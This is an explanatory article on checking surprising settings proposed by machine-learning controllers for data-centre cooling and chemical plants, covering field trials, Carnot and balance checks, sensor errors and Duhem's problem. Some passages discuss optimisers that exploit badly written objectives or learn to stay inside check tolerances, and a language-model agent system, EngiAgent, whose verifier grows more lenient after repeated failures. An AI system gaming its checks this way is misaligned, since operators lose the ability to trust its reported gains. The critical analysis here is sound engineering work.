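Google first used machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling systems in its data centres. Staff reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the result in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

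In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalls the first test. He and the plant operators looked at the AI's settings and thought, "There's no way this is right." They tried them anyway, and energy use fell. Gao says the system kept to the same temperature and equipment limits as before. He doesn't say what the settings were, so an outsider can't check them. He also now runs Phaidra, a company that sells similar controllers.

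By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that every five minutes it predicted the effects of many possible settings and discarded any whose effects were uncertain or that broke a safety limit. It sent the best settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Because the comparison was with the past, changes in weather, load or equipment might explain part of the gain.

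### Alternating days in two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a stronger test. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, at two sites. One was a university. The other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings as follows:

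1. It generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves, such as the highest permitted chiller setpoint.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 constrained quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes.
3. BCOOLER discarded any combination predicted to break one of these 24 observation constraints, after adding a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks.
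4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn.

BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% at the other. The project had already tuned the existing rules, so the saving might be larger at a typical plant.

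The optimiser's curse doesn't inflate these figures, because they come from energy measurements rather than BCOOLER's predictions. Chance is also unlikely to explain them. If adjusted daily energy use varied by 10%, the difference between two 45-day averages would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing hours with similar loads helps rule out a false saving from cooling the building less, provided the load figure reflects the heat that the chilled water removed.

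Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this evidence "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". Rawat doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. The checks below apply whether or not Google's system used reinforcement learning.

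### Later deployments

Phaidra's controllers later ran four linked cooling plants at a Merck vaccine factory in Pennsylvania. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) reports a 16.2% energy saving in a month-long trial at one plant in 2021, with staff entering the settings. Results were less impressive in 2022, when separate agents, one per plant, took over all four. The plants share one chilled-water loop, so Phaidra added a fifth agent to divide the load between them.

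Phaidra (2026) describes a newer agent for liquid-cooled AI servers, which adjusts the cooling when the servers' power rises instead of waiting for the coolant to warm. In live tests, it cut temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional control, and the cloud company CoreWeave is extending it across its liquid-cooled sites. The agent makes temperatures more stable, but this saves energy only if operators then run the coolant warmer.

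Other groups report savings too. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% at a working data centre whose controller learned from past records. Trane has since worked with a different system, BrainBox AI, and ESG Post covers a pilot at Amazon in *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*.

Percentage savings like these can come from both better efficiency and less cooling. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, report that their controller would cut the electricity used by an Australian university's chillers by 28%, from 92.35 to 66.49 MWh over two months. The average coefficient of performance, which is the cooling delivered divided by the electricity used, rose from 8.03 to 8.81. That increase would save only 9% of the electricity for the same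 cooling. The rest of the saving implies that the chillers delivered about 21% less cooling, although this estimate is rough because it relies on simple averages.

Musgrave and colleagues attribute part of the saving to matching cooling more closely to demand. That is a real improvement if the old controller overcooled the buildings, but they will get too warm if the new one underestimates demand.

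### Colder condenser water

A chiller moves heat from a building's chilled water into a second loop, the condenser water. This water goes to a cooling tower, where fans blow air past it and some of it evaporates, cooling the rest. The existing rules used a fixed target temperature for the condenser water. BCOOLER chose lower targets on average, so the tower fans used more power and the chillers used less.

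The second law sets the least work a chiller needs to remove heat Q from water at T_cold and reject it at T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. This is the Carnot limit:

least work = Q × (T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold

A chiller providing 1,000 kW of cooling at 5 °C (278 K) needs at least 90 kW of power (1,000 × 25/278) to reject the heat at 30 °C, and at least 72 kW to reject it at 25 °C.

The minimum power falls by 18 kW, but the saving can be larger because real chillers use more than the minimum. A chiller that removes 5 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity would use 200 kW at 30 °C. If its power falls in the same proportion as the minimum, it will use 160 kW at 25 °C, a saving of 40 kW. A reviewer who took 18 kW as the largest possible saving would wrongly reject this strategy. But a prediction that the chiller would use 60 kW at 25 °C would fail the check, because the minimum at that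 temperature is 72 kW.

The plant saves energy overall only if the fans and pumps need less than 40 kW extra. That depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water in the surrounding air. The closer the condenser water gets to it, the more air the tower needs. As a rough model, suppose the airflow is inversely proportional to the gap between the two temperatures and fan power rises with the cube of airflow. If the fans use 10 kW when the gap is 10 °C, the results are:

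| Wet-bulb temperature (°C) | Fan power for 30 °C water (kW) | Fan power for 25 °C water (kW) | Change in total plant power (kW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | −38 |
| 15 | 3 | 10 | −33 |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | +30 |

The extra fan power cancels the chiller saving at a wet-bulb temperature of about 19 °C. At 20 °C the fans would also have to run twice as fast, which may exceed their rating. Cooling the water only to 28 °C would still save about 6 kW. The best setpoint therefore changes with the weather, so a fixed one wastes energy.

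This fits the trial results, in which BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low loads. Luo and colleagues suggest another reason, that there is less to optimise when equipment runs close to its maximum capacity. Both could be true. They also compared a few periods with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of running chillers, and found that the plant used less total power when the condenser water was colder. The 9% and 13% savings include the effects of all BCOOLER's changes, so they don't show how much the colder condenser water contributed.

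BCOOLER could find the right balance because its score counted the energy used by the whole chiller plant. If it had counted only the chillers' energy, colder condenser water would have looked better even on the warm day in the table. The score leaves out the tower's water use, but water use should change little because the heat the tower rejects falls only from 1,200 to 1,160 kW. A reviewer should also look up the chiller manufacturer's minimum condenser water temperature, since many chillers need a certain pressure difference to circulate their refrigerant and oil.

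Google's 2018 controller may have used a similar strategy. One operator said it had learned to use winter conditions to "produce colder than normal water", but he didn't specify which water. Colder condenser water would help for the reason above. Colder water for the servers would normally make a chiller work harder, but in winter a tower may be able to supply it with the chiller off.

### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

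Chillers use less power when they produce warmer water, so a controller that saves energy will push the water towards its upper temperature limit. In one case, that limit was 45 °F (7.2 °C) at a sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller followed its setpoint using its own outlet sensor. The chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a supply reading of 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which raised the supply reading to 45 °F.

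If the heat leaves at 30 °C, making the water 2 °F warmer lowers the Carnot minimum work by about 5%. The saving is plausible, but it would be the same whether or not the water had exceeded its limit.

Luo and colleagues treat the 47 °F setpoint as a correct adjustment for a miscalibrated sensor. It was correct if the chiller's sensor read too high, but the same readings fit other explanations:

| Sensor error | True temperature with the 45 °F setpoint | True temperature with the 47 °F setpoint |
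| --- | --- | --- |
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | 43 °F | 45 °F, at the limit |
| Chiller sensor reads 1 °F high, supply sensor reads 1 °F low | 44 °F | 46 °F, over the limit |
| Supply sensor reads 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F, over the limit |

In all three cases the sensors read 47 and 45 °F after the change. BCOOLER's constraint applied to the supply reading, so whether it was met didn't depend on which explanation was correct. As at Byron, the disagreement between the sensors gives only the difference between their errors.

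Luo and colleagues point out that correctly calibrated sensors may still differ because they are in slightly different places. That is unlikely to explain this gap if only one chiller was running. The supply sensor is downstream, so the water would have to cool by 2 °F on the way, but chilled water warms up in pipes that run through a warm building. If a second chiller was running, it could have supplied colder water to the shared pipe, and both sensors could have been accurate.

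A heat balance across the chiller can help to identify the faulty sensor. Musgrave and colleagues give the cooling as

Q = flow × specific heat × (return temperature − outlet temperature)

Calculating Q from this equation requires the disputed outlet temperature, so the check needs a separate estimate of Q. The condenser water provides one, because the heat it carries away equals Q plus the chiller's electrical power. Suppose 43 kg of chilled water returns to the chiller each second at 55 °F and the chiller uses 200 kW. If the chilled water leaves at 45 °F, Q is 1,000 kW and the condenser water carries away 1,200 kW. If it leaves at 47 °F, Q is 800 kW and the condenser water carries away 1,000 kW.

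Measuring a difference of 200 kW requires good instruments. If the flow meters have standard errors of 3% and the other thermometers contribute an error of 0.2 °C on each side of the chiller, the combined uncertainty is about 75 kW. The test would then usually distinguish 45 from 47 °F, but it could not reliably distinguish either from 46 °F. With flow errors of 10%, the uncertainty would be nearly 170 kW and the test would be of little use.

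A third thermometer in the supply pipe is simpler. A reading of 45 °F would support Luo and colleagues' explanation, and one of 47 °F would mean the water was over the limit. The thermometer needs its own calibration, because the extra meter at Byron shared some of the original meters' error. If the existing sensors are removable, a technician can also test each one in crushed ice and water, which is at 32 °F.

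Some evidence supports Luo and colleagues. They report that recalibrating the chillers' sensors once caused a large jump in the readings, so those sensors do drift. If the chiller and supply sensors agreed afterwards, the chiller sensors were probably the inaccurate ones in that case.

Recalibration also creates a temporary risk. When a chiller sensor reads 2 °F high, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 45 °F. Once someone corrects the sensor, the same setpoint will produce water at 47 °F until the controller adapts. An accurate supply sensor would show that the water is 2 °F too warm, and the building's control system could return control to the old rules. If the supply sensor reads 2 °F low, the excess would go undetected indefinitely.

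The cautious choice is to leave the setpoint at 45 °F until someone has tested the sensors. This wastes about 5% of the chiller's energy for a few days if Luo and colleagues are right, but if they are wrong, it keeps the water within a limit that may protect comfort and control humidity, since warmer coils remove less moisture from the air.

Even a correct adjustment could save less than it seems to. BCOOLER's score covered the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air over cooling coils elsewhere in the building. With warmer water, those fans may have to move more air. If they use 50 kW and have to run 7% faster, they will use about 11 kW more, which exceeds the 10 kW saved by cutting a 200 kW chiller load by 5%. This loss may not occur if the coils have spare capacity, because their valves can open wider instead. Measuring the fans' power on alternate days would show whether it does.

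### Constraints that were too tight

The building managers could usually tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write their rules as a complete set of inequalities. Some constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted settings, so the old controller took over. Others were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues also found the old controller using settings that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them, and worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

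Engineers can find many such mistakes before a trial by testing the proposed limits on the plant's own records. If a limit rejects hours of normal operation, either the limit is too tight or the plant has an unnoticed problem. Someone who knows the equipment has to decide which, because past operation isn't always safe.

Limits that are too loose are harder to find than limits that are too tight, because a tight limit prompts people to investigate when it blocks savings or leaves no permitted settings. If engineers correct only the limits that obstruct the optimiser, the whole set will gradually become looser. They should therefore also test the limits on situations known to be unacceptable, and confirm that each one violates at least one limit.

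Such a test could also catch unit errors. Luo and colleagues found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. If someone applied a 45 °F limit to a Celsius sensor, for instance, the limit would allow water at 45 °C.

Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules, based on expert advice and past data, to choose how many chillers BCOOLER ran. They didn't leave this choice to the learned model because the model covered only the next 15 minutes, while the choice has longer effects, since a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours. In the simulated benchmark where running no chillers earned the best score, the learned policy chose the number itself.

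### Tests of expected responses

BCOOLER could choose good settings only if its model predicted what changing them would do. Early versions of the model ignored the settings almost completely, which made them useless for comparing strategies. Their low prediction error hid this problem. The old controller had rarely varied many of the settings, so the model could predict energy use accurately from the weather, the load and other sensor readings.

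Luo and colleagues exposed the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effects with a few dozen expected responses drawn from engineering knowledge and plant records. In one test, they raised and lowered a chiller's 42 °F setpoint by 0.5 °F. As a rough estimate from the Carnot limit, with heat rejected at 30 °C, water that is 0.5 °F warmer should reduce the chiller's energy use by about 1.2%. A model is wrong if it predicts that energy use will rise, or that it will fall by 10%.

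They combined the results into one score, which they mainly used to decide whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they reduced the model's sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions different inputs, sometimes accepting a larger ordinary prediction error. The model still predicted some responses incorrectly, including the effect of the number of condenser water pumps, so they trained it only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control. They had about ten times as much data from the old controller, but it varied too little to separate the effect of one setting from another.

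These tests examine the model before it proposes anything, so they can catch a fault that a check on one finished strategy might miss. But the expected responses may be wrong. Google's operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned from the earlier recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment. This can save energy, since two identical fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and, by the cube law, use about a quarter of the power. A test based on the assumption that every extra machine increases energy use would have rejected a model that had learned this.

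Luo and colleagues avoided this mistake with chillers by making the expected response depend on the load. In their data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons (2,800 kW).

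## What a failed check refutes and what a passed check supports

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily with the strategy. Suppose a reviewer calculates that a proposal would send more carbon out of a plant than goes in. The calculation combines a law (a plant cannot create carbon atoms), auxiliary assumptions (such as that the list of streams is complete) and the proposal's predicted flows. At least one of these must be false, but the calculation doesn't show which.

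The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction refutes a whole system of assumptions without showing which one is at fault. One of his examples is Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory, in which light consists of tiny particles, predicted the opposite. But that prediction also relied on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles, so the experiment didn't show which part of the system was wrong.

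The law is usually the last thing to suspect. Duhem writes that if a falling weight doesn't accelerate evenly, physicists will blame something like air resistance before they give up the law of falling bodies. Giving up the law would destroy a theory that explains many other experiments, and correcting for effects like air resistance has often worked.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives a numerical example. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's mechanics could not fully explain why the moon seemed to be speeding up. Their calculation assumed that neither tidal friction nor anything else was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation. Dorling starts with a 90% probability that Newton's theory is true and a 60% probability that the assumption is. After the conflict is taken into account, the theory's probability is still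 89.7%, while the assumption's falls to 0.3%.

The assumption still loses far more credibility than the theory even if it starts out as the more trusted of the two. If the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, they end at 56% and 7%. This happens because few rivals to Newton's theory would have predicted the speeding-up (Dorling guesses 2% of them, weighted by plausibility), but a change in the Earth's rotation could easily produce it. An engineer should likewise ask which mistake would have caused the particular failure observed. For example, a vent missing from the stream list explains why material seems to vanish, but not why extra material seems to appear.

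Engineers also have an advantage over Duhem's physicists, because they can check much of a plant piece by piece. Duhem compares a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to work from the symptoms, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. Like the watchmaker, an engineer can trace a pipe or test a thermometer in ice water without settling anything else first.

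### Which failures deserve the most weight

A sound strategy fails a check only if one of the check's auxiliary assumptions is wrong, so a failure is stronger evidence against the strategy when the check needs fewer assumptions. The counts below are rough because they depend on how finely one divides the assumptions. The figures in the last column are based on each assumption having an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

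| Check | Auxiliary assumptions | Chance that at least one is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass and energy balances | Three: complete streams, one basis for all figures, known accumulation | 14% |
| Thermodynamic limits | Five: the same three, plus the right temperatures and compositions, and the right arrangement of the process | 23% |
| Reaction rates and transport limits | About seven: the balance assumptions, plus the mixing pattern, the reaction route, the fitted range and the transfer rates | 30% |
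| Equipment ratings | Often unknown: the weather, pressure, wear or habits behind the figure | Cannot be calculated |

An individual check can be stronger than its family as a whole. The carbon ceiling on ethylene needs only the stream list and a consistent basis, so a claim that fails it is nearly always wrong. Belousov's oscillating reaction, Metcalfe's reactor and the oscillating catalysts all conflicted with thermodynamic or rate limits as people usually applied them. In each case, people had made a wrong assumption about how the process worked.

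Equipment ratings rank last as evidence of whether a gain is real, but safety limits still take priority in practice. A strategy that exceeds a relief valve's capacity cannot be used, even if it would save all the predicted steam.

### Excuses for a failed check

In *The Duhemian Argument* (published online in 2022), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argues that logic does not guarantee that every hypothesis can be saved from every possible finding by changing the auxiliary assumptions. An auxiliary assumption may still be at fault when a check fails, so a reviewer has to decide which excuses to accept.

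A workable rule is that the defender must name the faulty assumption, and a measurement that would reveal it, before anyone takes the measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases that illustrate this rule, although it doesn't propose the rule itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. That explanation failed, and Einstein's general relativity later provided the correct one. Both proposals were reasonable, and observers could test each by looking for the predicted planet.

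A defender of the cracker that supposedly turned ethane into 95% ethylene could say that the feed also contains propane. A laboratory can then test whether a feed sample contains enough propane to close the carbon balance. A defender who says only that real plants are complicated has given the laboratory nothing to test, so the strategy still fails the check. The rule doesn't require a full explanation of the strategy. Belousov could have measured whether his reaction was using up the bromate, even though he could not have explained its mechanism.

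A defender who can try one excuse after another for a failed check will eventually find a measurement that wrongly supports one, just as a reserved check used on enough proposals will eventually pass an unsound one.

*EngiAgent* (2026), which uses language-model agents to solve engineering problems, does nearly the opposite. After several failed verifications in a row, its software instructs the verifying model to be more lenient, to avoid endless retries. The verifier still looks for violations of core physical laws. But the standard drops just because the proposal keeps failing, whether or not anyone has found a fault in the check. A plant that adopted this practice would be most lenient towards proposals that had failed repeatedly.

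### A hundred surprising strategies

The strength of a pass or failure as evidence also depends on what optimisers tend to propose. Suppose that, of 100 surprising strategies, 20 are sound, 50 are model artefacts and 30 are balance-consistent exploitations. Suppose also that a set of first-principles checks fails 20% of the sound strategies, 90% of the artefacts and 5% of the exploitations.

| | Proposed | Fail | Pass |
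| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Model artefacts | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Balance-consistent exploitations | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50.5** | **49.5** |

Of the strategies that pass, 32% are sound (16 of 49.5), compared with 8% of those that fail (4 of 50.5). The checks therefore help separate sound strategies from unsound ones, but most of those that pass are still unsound.

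A pass is good evidence against an artefact, because sound strategies pass eight times as often as artefacts do (80% against 10%). But exploitations pass even more often than sound strategies, 95% of the time, so a pass makes exploitation slightly more likely relative to soundness. The overall effect of a pass depends on how common artefacts are relative to exploitations.

| Sound / artefacts / exploitations | Sound share of passes | Sound share of failures |
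| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 32% | 8% |
| 20 / 75 / 5 | 57% | 6% |
| 20 / 5 / 75 | 18% | 33% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 74% | 34% |

In the third row, a strategy that passes is less likely to be sound than one picked at random. This could happen at a plant with an excellent simulator and a badly written objective. With these failure rates, a pass stops being evidence that a strategy is sound once exploitations make up more than about 82% of the unsound strategies.

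A pass is also weaker evidence when the optimiser searches against the checks. If it learns to stay inside the tolerances and only half of the artefacts fail, the original mix gives 69.5 passes, of which 23% are sound, barely more than the 20% before checking.

In the original mix, physics checks that caught every artefact would raise the share of passing strategies that are sound only from 32% to 36%. Suppose instead that reviewers ask, for each passing strategy, who or what is made worse off to produce the gain. If they catch two-thirds of the exploitations this way and wrongly reject a tenth of the sound strategies, the share rises to 50%.

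All these rates are invented, and no published data give real ones for surprising strategies. Tests with deliberate faults can also overstate how well a check works. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform for AI agents in chemical engineering, includes automatic checks on a plant's design files. Its developers first planted 19 faults chosen to break particular rules, and they note that catching these doesn't show whether the checks would catch faults that no rule covers. In further tests, the checks missed such faults, even when another file contained the conflicting value.

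Simulated plants are a promising way to measure the error rates. *OperAItor* (2026) compares five ways of validating a language-model operator's commands, ranging from accepting anything the control system can execute to combining fixed admissibility rules with a prediction of the consequences. The comparison has to count both wrongly accepted and wrongly blocked commands, because an executable command can make a disturbance worse, and blocking every command would stop the ones that would have rescued the process.

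### Validating real-time optimisation

Chemical plants had a version of this problem long before language models. Every few hours or days, real-time optimisation software updates a model from plant measurements, calculates the most profitable setpoints and sends them to the controllers. Measurement noise affects the model, so the recommended setpoints move even when nothing in the plant has changed.

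Miletic and Marlin (1998), in *Online Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, test each recommendation before the plant adopts it. Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, adapt the method to a related kind of optimiser and set out the calculation:

1. Estimate the noise in the plant's measurements from recent data.
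2. Calculate how much that noise alone would scatter the recommended setpoints. The result is a covariance matrix Q.
3. Compare the recommended setpoints, u_new, with the present ones, u, by calculating T² = (u_new − u)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (u_new − u).
4. Adopt the change only if T² exceeds a control limit.

With two setpoints and 50 sets of readings, Cheng and Zafiriou use a T² limit of 10.53, which corresponds to 99% confidence. Suppose noise scatters the recommended temperature by 1 °C and the recommended flow by 0.05 kg per second, independently. A proposal to add 2 °C and 0.05 kg per second gives T² = 4 + 1 = 5, which is below the limit, so the setpoints stay the same. Adding 3 °C and 0.1 kg per second gives 9 + 4 = 13, so the setpoints change.

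In Miletic and Marlin's case studies, plants that used the test made fewer changes and earned more profit. Cheng and Zafiriou simulated a reactor whose model had the wrong reaction rates. The optimiser moved towards the best settings for 22 periods, and after that its recommendations were mostly noise. The test stopped the setpoints from wandering, but it also blocked one useful change in period 14, with no lasting effect. Cheng and Zafiriou acknowledge that the wandering reduced profit only slightly in this example.

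This check filters out noise well but is poor at screening surprising strategies, which usually pass easily because they are far from the present settings. A faulty model that recommends the same wrong temperature every time also passes easily.

A later paper by the same two researchers, *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, deals with models that are faulty because the data can't determine their parameters. For example, if a reactor has run only in a narrow temperature range, many pairs of A and E in the Arrhenius law fit the measured rates almost equally well but predict different rates at other temperatures. The paper describes a test that can keep such poorly determined estimates out of the optimisation, and demonstrates it on a case study.

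A model that fits its data well can still recommend poor operating settings. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a vinyl acetate plant whose most profitable settings they could calculate exactly. They then trained two kinds of model on data from the simulated plant. One had the plant's mass balances built in and used neural networks only for the reaction rates, while the other was fitted entirely from data. Both matched the measurements closely, and retraining them from different random starting points hardly changed their predictions.

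Yet the settings the models recommended were often poor. In the worst cases, settings from the model with built-in balances lost nearly 30% of the available profit, and those from the fully data-driven model lost over 50%. Profit at the true optimum was only 7.4% of revenue, so a 30% loss of profit equals about 2% of revenue. When margins are this thin, small prediction errors can easily cause a loss of that size.

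This result undermines the common practice of taking reassurance from agreement among several trained copies of a model. The copies learned from the same data by the same method, so they can share the same error. Restarting the search from many points gave a more useful warning, because searches on the simulated plant led to a single best strategy, while searches on the trained models led to many false ones. Real plants can have several good strategies, so finding many is a reason to investigate them, not to reject them all.

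Dake and colleagues recommend that a data-driven model should at least find the known optimum on a benchmark like theirs before anyone considers testing it on a plant. This is a sensible minimum, because if a method fails on a process with a known answer, there is little reason to trust it where the answer is unknown. But success on the vinyl acetate benchmark doesn't show that a model of some other plant is right.

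### A procedure for surprising proposals

These arguments suggest an order of work for a surprising proposal:

1. Compare it with the plant's safety limits, and stop if it exceeds one.
2. Recompute the gain with a method that shares as little as possible with the optimiser.
3. If a check fails, find the failing assumption, test it and run all the checks again.
4. Work out where the gain comes from, and who or what pays for it.
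5. Run a limited, reversible trial with independent meters, and record stocks at the start and end.

An optimiser predicted that an unfamiliar combination of reflux, pressure and feed temperature would cut the column's steam use by 8%. Suppose the column uses 20 tonnes of steam an hour and stays within its safety limits. The saving is 1.6 tonnes an hour, or about 930 kW of heat, so a reviewer would expect the condenser's duty to fall by about the same amount. In a full simulation, it falls by only 350 kW, so the energy balance fails by 580 kW.

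The reviewer looks for an assumption that would produce this gap and finds that the calculation used the old feed temperature. Under the proposal, 40 tonnes of feed an hour arrive 15 °C warmer. If each kilogram takes 3.5 kJ to warm by one degree, the feed brings in an extra 580 kW and the balance closes.

Whether the site saves the full 8% still depends on what heats the feed. If the heat would otherwise be thrown away, it does. If the heat comes from a steam heater in the next unit, that unit uses 580 kW more and the site saves only 350 kW, or 3% of the column's steam. The saving should also be checked against any losses in product quality, stocks, equipment life and spare capacity.

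One fault can hide others, so it is important to rerun all the checks after each repair. When *ChemE-as-Code* increased the capacity of its example plant, the checks flagged balance errors and 105 out-of-date stream values. The checks stop at the first broken layer, so they did not flag most of the later design work that also had to change.

The trial has to last long enough to measure the gain. Suppose daily steam use per tonne of product has a standard deviation of 5%, and the plant alternates between old and new settings. After ten days on each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an 8% saving, but detecting a 3% saving reliably would take about 50 days on each.

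A longer trial also makes errors in the stock readings matter less.

Moving towards the new settings in small steps is safer because staff can turn back early, but it is slower because halving the expected effect quadruples the number of days needed to detect it. Some sound strategies also show little gain until the change is large enough, as with the oscillating catalysts, which gained almost nothing from slow switching. A trial should therefore have a stopping rule, written in advance, that distinguishes "no gain yet" from "getting worse".

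Of these steps, trials have the most evidence, with the alternating-day results from two buildings and the tracer test that settled the dispute at Byron. However, a short trial can't reveal slow wear or rare breakdowns. There is good evidence, from the oil-well study, that independent recalculation catches surrogate errors, but a full simulator can contain the same wrong assumption as the optimiser. The evidence for finding the failing assumption comes mostly from individual cases such as Neptune. Asking who is left worse off has the least support. Simulations show that the problem exists, but no published study appears to have measured how often reviewers catch it by asking.

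US law already requires some of this at sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, requires them to have written procedures for managing changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before each change, the site must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time period it needs, any new operating procedures and who must authorise it. The site must also train affected staff before starting up the changed process. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt.

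A surprising strategy that changes the operating procedures would fall under this rule, and the site can use the required time period to set an end date for a trial. The rule is harder to apply to an AI controller that picks new settings every five minutes, because nobody could authorise each one. It makes more sense to review the controller itself and the range of settings it may use. The review covers safety and health but not whether a predicted saving is real, so a site that relies on it alone could adopt a strategy that is safe but saves nothing.
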